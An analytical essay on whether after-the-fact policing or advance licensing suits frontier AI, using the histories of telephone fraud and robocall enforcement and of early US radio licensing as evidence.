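# Build-then-police governance of the telephone, radio, the internet and encryption, and how far it fits frontier AI

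## The argument for policing after release, and how to test it

Governments have two basic ways of handling a technology that people can misuse. Under control before release, a maker or user needs a licence, test or approval before selling, using or exporting it, as with new medicines in most countries. Under build-then-police, people release the technology without permission, and criminal law, enforcement agencies, lawsuits and technical fixes deal with misuse after it happens. The telephone and the internet are the usual examples. Radio fits less well, since most governments ended up licensing it. Much of the current argument over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is about whether build-then-police worked as well as people remember and whether it would work again.

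### The claim as people make it for AI

Steven Sinofsky, who once ran the Windows business at Microsoft and is now a board partner at the venture investor Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Hardcore Software* on 29 September 2026, in a post on government control of AI, that US government control of technology has gone together with abuse of that technology. He gave encryption as an example. For decades Washington restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and pressed for spare keys that officials could use. His warning about what states do with control once they have it is separate from the claim that new controls are mostly unnecessary. That claim came up in July on Andreessen Horowitz's own podcast, where Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed why existing laws may already deal with many of the risks people attribute to AI.

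Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) holds the same position. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, the firm argues that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws should apply when someone uses AI to break the law, and that legislators should add to those laws only when there is evidence that AI itself has increased a risk. The firm invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules, which is a reason to check the history carefully, though that doesn't make it wrong.

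John Chisholm gave a fuller version of this argument in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published in October 2026 by the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group. He points out that fraud is illegal with or without AI, that negligence law covers developers and the businesses that deploy their products, and that wire-fraud and identity-theft statutes cover voice cloning. Judges then refine these laws through real disputes, whereas a legislature drafting in a panic would have to guess. Chisholm also argues that regulators tend to refuse approval, because a drug that kills someone leads to hearings while the effects of keeping a drug off the market go unseen. He accepts that a rule made before anyone is hurt can be justified if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

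Chisholm's main example is a 2024 ruling in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. This was an easy liability case because the defendant was a wealthy, well-known company, the customer knew exactly what had gone wrong and who was responsible, and the loss was a few hundred dollars. The ruling establishes that the law covers harm done through AI, but most of the disagreement is about whether anyone will find the wrongdoer in other cases and whether the wrongdoer can pay.

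### Other readings of the record

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017, takes social media as the precedent and draws the opposite lesson in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). He says the platforms let outside researchers see their data for a while, then withdrew access because no US law required them to keep it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising in 2021. Twitter ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Belli sees AI companies in the same position now. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 depend mainly on tests that the companies design and run themselves. Chatbots will also be harder for outsiders to audit than social media, because only the user and the company see a conversation.

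Belli would prefer something like European food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples. This approach combines duties from the start with policing throughout, and it doesn't require the state to approve every product.

Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* raises a different problem with the encryption example, which is that it may be an exception. Leicht counts the encryption dispute among the few occasions when modern states tried to lock a technology down and failed. Leicht does not welcome state control of AI, but expects today's governments to be far better at it than past rulers were at controlling the printing press. If Leicht is right, the encryption dispute is weak evidence of how state control normally works.

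In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan accept much of the argument for relying on existing law, noting that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already crimes. But they propose preventive rules for the five to ten American firms that build the most powerful systems, because those systems may soon enable large cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon.

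Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to improve fast and change a great deal, but think that slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit how fast its effects arrive. The remedy they consider neglected is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. Resilience does not fit neatly under build-then-police or control before release. A hospital that can keep working while its computers are down limits the damage from an attack whether or not anyone licensed the attacker's tools or ever catches the attacker.

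Governments have already begun to control AI before release, somewhat haphazardly. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Fortune (2026) that frontier models do need assessment before release, and that Washington was right to act on a security concern about Anthropic's Fable model. He complained that export controls were the only tool the government had found it could use. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three AI companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency that once tried to hold back strong encryption, of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

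### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard argument against waiting to see which harms turn up and then regulating those. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

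Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, uses the internet as an example. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), he suggests that a different original design for the Domain Name System, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments. He does not claim that earlier government control would have produced a better internet, only one with different trade-offs.

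Advocates of early rules have to guess at the harm, and they can easily regulate the wrong thing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In the same month, OpenAI released o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which reason at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

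Regulators who wait may act too late. Belli notes that strong privacy laws, where countries passed them at all, came long after social media companies had built their businesses on personal data, and that the advertising model survived Europe's privacy regulation. So build-then-police depends on somebody noticing the harm while it is still practical to do something about it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to reduce the ignorance with early rules meant mainly to inform the public and the government about what the large developers are finding. Collingridge himself advised favouring choices that remain easy to correct.

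### Lawsuits after harm, or rules before it

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability does better than regulation, and when it does worse, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money preventing it, up to the point where further precautions cost more than the harm they avert. In theory, liability therefore makes inspectors unnecessary. Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether the theory holds.

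Knowledge of the risk matters because liability lets the party that might cause the harm choose its own precautions. This is an advantage if that party understands its activity better than any official could, but a rule works better if the government knows more or can afford research that no single firm would pay for.

Ability to pay matters because a court can't collect money that the defendant doesn't have. Take a firm worth $1 billion whose product carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion ÷ 1,000, or $100 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion ÷ 1,000, or $1 million. Suppose a $20 million safety measure would remove the risk altogether. The measure would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but a firm that considered only its legal liability wouldn't buy it. Compulsory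 insurance narrows this gap, but only up to the amount insurers will cover. The biggest AI developers are worth far more than $1 billion, so they would reach the limit of what they can pay only in much larger disasters, while a small company that adapts someone else's model would reach its limit quickly.

The chance of escaping suit matters because a penalty deters less when it is rarely imposed, and this is as true of fines as of damages. If a fraudster gains $10,000 from each attempt and the police catch one attempt in 200, the penalty must exceed $2 million, or 200 times the gain, to make fraud unprofitable on average. Few fraudsters have that much. If the fraudster has only $50,000 and can't be punished in any other way, the police would have to catch more than one attempt in five. Prison can deter people with no money, but only those whom the police can identify and reach.

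Attribution, working out who is responsible for a harmful act, therefore matters much more than the wording of the statute. The other way to deter misuse is to reduce the gain from it. If the fraudster needs a bank to collect the money, and the bank blocks nine payments in ten, the average gain falls to $1,000 and the necessary penalty to $200,000, with no extra arrests. A chokepoint is a party that many misusers depend on and that can be made to refuse them.

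Administrative cost usually favours liability, because courts need to act only when somebody gets hurt, while a licensing agency has to examine harmless activities as well as dangerous ones. Shavell thought that knowledge, too, generally favours liability, but that regulation is favoured when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or might escape being sued. Since activities tend to have some features that favour each tool, he expected a sensible society to use both.

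Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard, raises the opposite worry in *Steelmanning AI Policy with the AI Rosetta Stone* (2026). He argues that courts measure one person's loss well but have no good way to weigh it against everyone else's benefit. A maker that pays for all the harm but collects only a little of the benefit may hold back a product worth having. Chisholm says much the same of drug regulators, so this worry hardly favors either side.

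### What RAND's comparison found

Vermeer's RAND report is the most systematic comparison of the kind these arguments rely on. It covers four technologies and rates each on traits that affect how well a government can control it. Vermeer chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI the same way.

| Technology | Risky to safety or security | Both civilian and military uses | Hard for newcomers to compete | Physical assets to control |
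|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concluded that no single precedent fits and the right one depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, light regulation like the internet's will be enough. If it is dangerous and cheap to build, Vermeer leaned towards the genetic engineering model of shared norms among researchers, and warned against the encryption model, in which governments tried to stop software from spreading.

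Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This leaves a gap when assessing build-then-police, because a technology released with few controls can do a great deal of harm without breaching any. The "No" in the internet's row reflects its early years, and Vermeer acknowledges that safety and security concerns arose only much later. The table cannot show how long those concerns took to arise, or how long it then took to reduce the harm.

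### Five yardsticks

A fairer test tracks the harm itself, starting with the lag between the first recorded misuse and a remedy that measurably reduced it. Passing a law doesn't by itself end the lag. If a legislature bans something in the third year and the harm only starts to fall in the fifteenth, the lag is fifteen years, and if the harm never falls, the lag has no end date.

A measured reduction requires figures for the harm before and after the remedy. Counts of arrests, fines or blocked messages measure effort, and they can rise while victims' losses rise too. Good figures are often missing, and then nobody knows whether the remedy reduced the harm.

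The account should include the damage that remedies themselves cause. Vermeer traces security holes that researchers were still finding in 2015 and 2023 to the weak encryption that export rules had encouraged. The account should also include who was harmed before the remedy arrived, since the people who lose their savings during a fifteen-year lag are seldom the people who profited from the early release. Finally, it should distinguish harm that can be undone, such as a stolen payment that a bank can refund, from harm that cannot, such as a death or the release of a file that thousands of strangers have copied.

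Seven cases are old enough to judge this way: telephone fraud and nuisance calls, radio interference, the hate broadcasts in Rwanda, spam and computer intrusion, illegal content on online platforms, export controls on encryption, and crime on encrypted networks. They include successes and failures, and in some, governments chose control before release. This variety partly answers Leicht's point about unusual examples.

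Frontier AI needs to be divided up before it can be compared with these earlier technologies. Users can reach a hosted model only through its operator's servers, so the operator is a chokepoint. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. An AI agent pursues a task through many steps, using tools and computers with little human direction. When an agent does harm, it may be hard to say which person, if any, intended it.

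## Telephone fraud, nuisance calls and robocalls

AT&T's Bell System ran almost the whole American telephone network for most of the twentieth century. It owned the long-distance circuits, most of the local lines and switches, and for a long time the telephones in people's homes. An antitrust settlement broke it up in 1984, and thousands of companies now carry calls. People misused the network under both arrangements, and each time the main response came afterwards. The telephone therefore offers a rare comparison, in which the market changes while the technology and the country stay roughly the same.

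### Blue boxes and Greenstar

In the 1950s AT&T began letting customers dial long-distance calls without an operator, so its switches had to pass instructions to each other. They used audible tones on the same circuit that carried the conversation, and AT&T published the frequencies in its own technical journal. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz meant a circuit was idle.

Anyone who could produce the right tones could therefore send commands to the network. A caller dialled a toll-free number and played a 2,600-hertz tone into the phone. This signalled to the distant switch that the caller had hung up, so it waited for a new call. The local switch, which kept the billing record, still showed a call to a toll-free number. The caller then played the tones that stood for digits and got a free call to almost anywhere. Devices that made these tones were known on the street as "blue boxes", according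 to Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991), which introduces excerpts from government hearings of the 1970s. Ron Rosenbaum's Esquire article, *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (1971), made the technique famous. Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak read it and sold about $6,000 worth of their own boxes before founding Apple.

AT&T's first large response was to listen in on calls. It began a secret programme called Greenstar in 1962, according to an interview with the historian Phil Lapsley in The Verge Today's *What todays hackers owe phone phreaks*. The equipment plugged into a switch and compared the tones the switch had generated with the tones on the line. A control tone that the switch had not sent suggested a blue box. AT&T tapped some 33 million calls, according to Exploding the Phone's *News, Updates, and Events*, on the website for Lapsley's book. AT&T kept the programme secret even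 while prosecutors were bringing cases, so it is hard to say how many convictions relied on it. The harm to privacy is easier to see, since almost all of those calls must have been innocent. In 1968 a federal wiretap law limited random monitoring by phone companies to checks on equipment and service quality.

Once AT&T had a suspect, prosecution usually succeeded. In 1976 police arrested 160 people for using such boxes, and courts convicted 144 of them. But there were few arrests, and some people continued after being caught. John Draper, the best-known of the "phone phreaks", got five years' probation after a 1972 arrest and was back in jail for toll fraud in 1977, according to TechRadar.

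The losses did not fall either. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a 1978 newspaper article, reports that AT&T estimated its losses to toll theft in 1977 at about $27 million, a record. People did much of this without electronics, by charging calls to strangers' credit cards or telling the operator that they had misdialled. The amount lost to blue boxes is unknown. *The Blue Box and Ma Bell*, from the hacker magazine Phrack, argues that the calls were so hard to trace that nobody could say whether the loss was $100 or $1 billion.

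From 1976, AT&T moved the control signals onto separate data links between switches, which callers could not reach, so blue boxes stopped working on each circuit as it was converted. The first known boxes date from around 1960. The remedy began about fifteen years later and took roughly another ten to reach most of the network. AT&T could do this because it owned the switches at both ends. It also wanted to set up calls faster and tie up fewer circuits, and fraud losses of $27 million a year might not have justified the expense alone.

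Fraud continued, but fraudsters had to find other methods. The criminologists Bichler and Clarke describe later schemes in which callers routed fraudulent calls through businesses' private telephone exchanges. Each business owned its exchange and could secure it, so the problem was much smaller than a flaw in every long-distance circuit in the country.

### Harassing calls and Caller ID

Blue boxes cost AT&T money, but obscene and threatening calls mostly hurt its customers, and the company never screened millions of calls to find such calls.

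In 1968 Congress made it a federal crime to place obscene calls across state lines, to ring someone's phone repeatedly to harass them, or to call anonymously with intent to annoy, abuse or threaten. The maximum penalty was a $500 fine and six months in jail. State laws covered local calls. Enforcing these laws required identifying the caller, which was slow with mechanical switches. A technician had to trace the connection by hand from one switch to the next while the line stayed open, so victims had to keep the caller talking.

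Computerised switches made tracing much easier because they kept a record. By the early 1990s, many phone companies let a victim dial a short code after a call to have the caller's number stored for the police. Caller ID, which companies introduced from the late 1980s, showed the number before anyone picked up. It made identifying callers routine, whereas the police had previously done so only in a few serious cases. People phoning helplines or calling from women's shelters had good reasons to hide their numbers, so regulators required companies to let callers block the display.

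Caller ID was reliable only as long as the phone company supplied the number. Business exchanges and, later, internet calling services let the customer's own equipment supply it. By the mid-2000s, the Alaska State Legislature's *Sponsor Statement* for a bill on the subject warned that individuals and commercial services could display any number on a victim's screen, and that some banks relied on the displayed number to decide whether to discuss an account. Congress responded with the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans false caller information when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or obtain something of value.

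Caller ID had solved much of the problem of identifying callers, but fraudsters could now make it display a bank's number while claiming to be the bank.

### Cheap calls and thousands of carriers

The price of a call used to deter much telephone abuse. Fifty years ago a domestic long-distance call cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and companies rounded up to the next whole minute, according to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telephone and radio regulator. Wholesale calls to American mobile phones now cost less than a penny a minute from almost anywhere in the world, and many carriers bill in six-second units.

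Suppose a fraudster plays a recorded message in a million six-second calls. At the lowest of the old rates, the calls cost $0.25 each, or $250,000 in total. At a penny a minute with six-second billing, they cost a tenth of a cent each, or $1,000 in total. If one call in 100,000 finds a victim who loses $500, the campaign brings in $5,000. That is five times what the calls cost today, but in 1975 the campaign would have lost $245,000. Spam email can also profit from very few victims because each message costs so little to send.

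Competition also changed who bears the loss. When someone used a blue box, AT&T, which owned the switches, lost the revenue. With a robocall, the person who answers loses money or time, while the carrier that let the call in gets paid for it. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." The FCC describes some of these carriers as internet calling firms with minimal staff, rented servers, online sign-up and virtual offices, competing on thin margins for robocall traffic. Larger carriers in the middle of the route tend to dislike very short calls, which take up capacity and earn them little, but they have often carried them anyway.

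Under the Bell monopoly, one company had both the motive and the power to fix the network, at least where its own money was at stake. That doesn't make the monopoly the better arrangement, because customers paid for it on every long-distance bill, and the cheap calls that help fraudsters also help everyone else.

### The laws

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice to homes unless the person has agreed or an exception applies. Similar rules for mobile phones also cover automatic diallers. People can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. This works against a bank or retailer that calls without permission, because the victim can find the company and it can pay, but it doesn't help against a caller nobody can identify.

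The Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission opened in 2003, also cut calls from companies that obey the law. People add their numbers to the list, and telemarketers have to check it and not call those numbers. But a fraudster who is already breaking several laws has no reason to check it. In 2024 the FCC still received 73,028 complaints that involved sales calls to registered numbers, up from 57,917 in 2023 but below the 92,043 of 2020.

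By the late 2010s the problem was clearly one of identifying callers and enforcing the law against them, and Congress passed the TRACED Act of 2019 to address it. Under the act, the FCC no longer had to send a warning before proposing a fine for illegal robocalls, and it had four years instead of one to bring a case for intentional violations. The act also provided for a single industry consortium to trace suspicious calls and required carriers to adopt a system for signing calls, known as STIR/SHAKEN after two sets of technical standards. Large carriers had to have it running on the internet-based parts of their networks by mid-2021.

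### How a carrier signs a call

The purpose of signing is to let the last carrier on the route check whether the first carrier vouched for the caller's number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from May, describes the process in detail. In a simple case it goes like this:

1. A carrier applies to an industry administrator for a token showing that it may take part. It needs a company number, a revenue filing and an entry in the FCC's register of carriers.
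2. It presents the token to one of eleven approved certificate issuers and receives a digital certificate, which expires after a time and has to be renewed.
3. A customer places a call. The carrier decides how much it knows about the customer and gives the call a level, A, B or C.
4. It puts the calling number, its own identity and the level into a small data packet, signs the packet with its secret key, and sends it along with the request to set up the call.
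5. The carrier at the receiving end looks up the matching public key and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the number on the way, the check fails.
6. The receiving carrier feeds the result into the software that decides whether to connect the call, block it, or label it as probable spam.

Level A means that the carrier originated the call, knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use that number. Level B means that the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. Level C is for calls that arrive from elsewhere, typically abroad, for which the carrier can record only that the call came in through its equipment.

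A valid signature at level A therefore proves that a particular carrier vouched for the number, but not that the carrier checked it or that the call is honest. A company calling from its own legitimate number to sell a fake insurance policy would qualify for level A.

### Where signing breaks down

Many carriers give level A to calls that shouldn't get it. The FCC's proposals cite an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried level A or B. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. That is an improvement on the 89.4% reported for the same ranking in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), but an A from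 such a carrier still means very little.

Some of the errors are honest mistakes. A business may get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, so neither company can verify everything that level A is supposed to certify. The carrier that puts the call on the network may also sell capacity to a reseller, who sells it to another reseller, so the carrier signs the call knowing only the first reseller. The FCC suspects that fraudsters deliberately use these gaps.

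Calls can also lose their signatures on the way, because signatures travel only over internet-based networks and many smaller carriers still use older switching equipment. This equipment often uses Signalling System 7, a later version of the separate control channel that made the blue box useless. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that 85% of traffic between the biggest carriers had a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, five years after the deadline for large carriers. This was the highest share it had recorded, up from 38.0% the previous September.

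The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, an industry body, sets the rules for the call-signing system and can withdraw the token of a carrier that signs falsely. Its report on 2025, STI-GA (2026), praises the industry's ability to react quickly and describes the authority's own response to that year's government action as quick and appropriate. In the FCC's less flattering account, the authority told the agency that, on its own initiative, it had permanently withdrawn tokens only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue figures used to calculate them. It had acted against other carriers after FCC enforcement, and had pressed some to correct their signing after complaints. To the FCC's knowledge, the authority has never suspended or removed a certificate issuer.

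This result is strange, because carriers should be a chokepoint for illegal calls. The FCC counted 10,872 registered carriers in April 2026, against 471 million retail phone connections, so watching carriers is a far smaller job than watching callers. ZipDX, a conference-calling company that studies robocalls, found that just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Other carriers could refuse their traffic but often have not, even when the evidence was clear. Consumer advocates gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco, a carrier whose scam calls other networks kept accepting after repeated traces had led back to it.

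### Tracing calls and cutting off carriers

The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium that traces suspicious calls under the TRACED Act, starts with the carrier that delivered the call and asks which carrier it got the call from. It then asks that carrier the same question, and so on until it reaches the origin or a carrier doesn't answer. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each step. Since January 2024 carriers have had 24 hours to answer.

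The group traced 3,606 suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, along with 1,408 live calls, up from 607 live calls in 2023. In 69% of completed traces, the originating carrier warned or dropped its customer, down from 84% in 2023. A warning is a light penalty, and a customer dropped by one carrier can sign up with another.

The carriers keep changing. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, which summarises a presentation by the group, reports an average of 30 or more newly identified carriers a month. Some entries in the FCC's register used the stolen identities of real companies. The share of traces ending abroad fell from about half in 2020 to less than a tenth in 2025, but the country is taken from the carrier's own filing, so the fall may not be real progress.

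Fines have mostly failed. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2019 that the FCC had ordered robocallers and others to pay $208 million since 2015 and had collected $6,790. In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fines under the main robocall statute. The FCC lists ten unpaid penalties that it has referred to the Justice Department since 2018. Two of them, against the Rising Eagle and Sumco groups, total more than $500 million. Bigger fines would not help, as Shavell's analysis would predict.

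The FCC has had more success in making carriers refuse each other's traffic. Every carrier must be listed in a database with its plan for limiting illegal calls, and other carriers may not accept traffic directly from one that the agency has removed. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to fix their filings. The following August the FCC (2025) removed 185 carriers that had turned up in call traces, and then more than 1,200 others. The larger group was removed for failing to keep accurate paperwork, so its size is a poor measure of how much fraud they carried. The FCC (2026) cut off 14 more in September 2026, and in November another eight that had ignored repeated requests for information about suspicious calls. Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, puts the total since January 2025 at more than 1,400. Networks must block a carrier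 within two days of its removal, whereas the agency can pursue a fine for years without result.

The agency has also restricted access to phone numbers. In December 2025 it tightened its rules for internet calling firms that get numbers directly, since robocallers had been using such firms to get around signing and tracing (FCC, 2025). In November 2026 it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American numbers, citing national security as well as robocalls (Mack, 2026). Access to numbers has thus become a kind of licence, which gives the agency some control over companies before they enter a network that once let them in and dealt with trouble later.

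The calls have not stopped. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and publishes the usual estimates, put the number of robocalls at about 58 billion in 2019, the year of the TRACED Act, and about 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, with annual totals staying between 50 and 55 billion for five years.

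YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) puts the twelve-month total of robocalls at 48.7 billion, the lowest since late 2022. The monthly count reached a low in October 2025, two months after the big round of removals, which is consistent with the removals having helped. But it then rose by more than 15%, to 4.35 billion in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). About half of those calls, 2.13 billion, were telemarketing or suspected scams. The rest include appointment reminders and other calls that people may want, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

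Complaints to the FCC about faked caller numbers fell from 53,763 in 2020 to 29,180 in 2024, and call signing may explain part of the drop. People may also have stopped bothering to complain, or stopped answering calls from strangers, which is itself a harm caused by the problem. Since 1991, the law seems to have restrained businesses that wanted to stay legal, but to have produced at best a modest recent fall in other unwanted calls.

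### The New Hampshire calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters began to receive a recorded message urging them not to vote, in an AI-cloned version of President Biden's voice. The message was false, and the recording cost $150 to make. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known political operative in the state who had nothing to do with the message. Any damage it did was done by the time the polls closed.

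Tracing was quick by the standards of telephone fraud. By 6 February the FCC had identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that put the calls on the network, and had written to demand an explanation. Lingo had signed 3,978 of the calls at level A, relying only on its customer's certification that it had a right to use the numbers. Signatures meant to prevent number faking were therefore attached to calls showing a faked number.

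The trace led to companies, not to the person behind the calls. Later that month, the magician who had made the recording told reporters that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid for it, and Kramer then admitted it. Identifying him might well have taken longer if the magician had not spoken to reporters.

The law needed little adjustment. In February the FCC ruled unanimously that the 1991 act's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. The ruling took less than three weeks and needed no vote in Congress, which supports Chisholm's side of the argument. But it mattered less than one might expect, because the FCC based its penalty against Kramer on the false caller number, which would have been just as illegal if a human had done the impersonation.

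In May the agency proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. Lingo, which had a business to protect, settled in August for $1 million and promised stricter checks. The FCC made Kramer's fine final on 30 September and referred it, still unpaid, to the Justice Department on 3 December.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on eleven felony charges of voter suppression and eleven misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted to arranging the calls, so the trial was about whether doing so amounted to the crimes charged. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and Kramer told the court that the calls were meant as a warning about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. The verdict did not affect the $6 million fine, which came from a separate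 federal case.

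## Radio interference and the turn to licensing

Radio operators can transmit without going through a company's switches, as anyone misusing the telephone had to. A transmitter reaches every receiver in range, and two operators on the same frequency can drown each other out, so interference often harms people who have no connection to either operator. The United States let anyone transmit until December 1912. It then required licences, but officials had to grant one to every eligible applicant until Congress let them refuse in 1927.

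### Amateurs and false distress calls

The first radio hobbyists built transmitters from instructions in magazines, and nobody knows how many there were. In March 1910, a New York correspondent reported over 50,000 boys' stations in America, in an article held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Two years later Hugo Gernsback, who sold radio parts to amateurs, claimed 400,000. Most amateurs used spark transmitters, which spread their energy over a wide range of wavelengths, so receivers tuned to other wavelengths still picked them up.

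The Navy was complaining by 1902. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes a letter from that year urging the government to regulate radio before vested interests grew strong enough to block a law. Collingridge made the same argument nearly eighty years later. President Theodore Roosevelt's cabinet agreed in April 1904 that the government should supervise radio in peacetime and control it completely in war, but Congress took another eight years to act.

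Meanwhile, interference was hampering rescues. In January 1909, after a collision left the liner Republic sinking off Massachusetts, a revenue cutter went to four reported positions looking for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Captain Says Amateurs Interfere With Wireless* (1909) reports that the cutter's captain complained of constant interference from amateurs. He blamed both the amateurs and other people's private messages for a twelve-hour wait for a reply from Washington. That March, boats searched all night off Newport, Rhode Island, for a ship that did not exist. A naval officer there traced the calls to amateur experimenters, according to the Monitor's *Wireless Amateurs Send Fake Messages of Wreck* (1909). In 1912, novice operators held up a distress message from the destroyer Terry for more than an hour, according to Electrician and Mechanic's *Navy to War on Wireless Novices*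 (1912).

Companies also caused interference, and did so deliberately. In September 1910 the steamer Western States broke down on Lake Erie with 300 passengers aboard, and its operator called the United Wireless station in Buffalo for help. The Society of Wireless Pioneers' *Interference Machines* (2022) quotes the Buffalo operator as saying that a station of the rival Clark company switched on an "interference machine" before the ship could explain what was wrong. The ship was in no immediate danger.

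In 1907 no law prohibited radio interference, and White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* recounts that the authorities could find no legal way to stop an amateur who was maliciously jamming the Washington Navy Yard. Some amateurs policed each other. In Chicago, which had about 800 stations in 1910, one of the amateurs' rules for members was not to interfere with commercial stations "or one day you will miss your antennae."

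Better receivers would have solved part of the problem. A 1909 handbook argued that the amateurs were only exposing the need for more selective tuning, and the Navy's equipment was primitive even for its day. But better tuning does not help against hoax distress calls, which do harm because receivers pick them up clearly.

### The 1912 act

A radio law was already in progress by early 1912, partly because the United States had to conform to an international radio convention due that summer. The sinking of the Titanic on 15 April sped it up. The U.S. Congress (1912) passed the Radio Act on 13 August, and it took effect four months later.

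Anyone sending signals across state lines now needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Anyone who transmitted without one risked a $500 fine and the loss of their equipment. Most amateurs were limited to one kilowatt of power and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which at the time gave only a short range. Every station had to stop sending when it heard a distress signal. Deliberate interference was punishable by up to a year in prison, and sending a false distress call by up to five years.

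The licence also made attribution easier, because it recorded who owned each station, where it was and roughly how far it could reach. Inspectors closed unlicensed stations, and White says the rules made amateurs more disciplined while their numbers kept growing. Nobody seems to have counted hoaxes or blocked messages before and after licensing, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Almost eleven years passed between the Navy's first complaints and the first compulsory licences.

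### Two rulings that gutted the act

Congress wrote the 1912 act for ships and telegraph companies sending messages to each other, when broadcasting to the public barely existed. Barnouw, in *Tower in Babel*, counts one station with a licence for regular broadcasting in 1920, KDKA in Pittsburgh, and more than 500 that went on the air in 1922. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, at first put the private stations on two frequencies and later began to assign specific frequencies to individual stations.

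Intercity Radio ran a wireless telegraph service from New York. When its licence expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ordered him to issue the licence. He could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference, but he could not refuse a licence. As evidence that Congress had meant to list stations rather than select them, the judges cited a House committee report that compared the licences to the register of some 25,000 merchant ships.

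The other ruling took away his power over frequencies and hours. Zenith, a radio manufacturer, was licensed to broadcast from Illinois on one wavelength, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times and on a different frequency, 910 kilocycles (329.5 metres), one of six that American officials had informally agreed to leave to Canada. The government prosecuted, and on 16 April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois found for Zenith.

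The judge reasoned that Congress had written its own regulations into the act and had given Hoover no power to add more. The only regulation on sharing time protected naval and military stations. If the act did let Hoover divide hours between two companies, it gave him no standard for doing so, which raised a constitutional problem. The judge also reasoned that nobody should be convicted of a crime under a statute this unclear.

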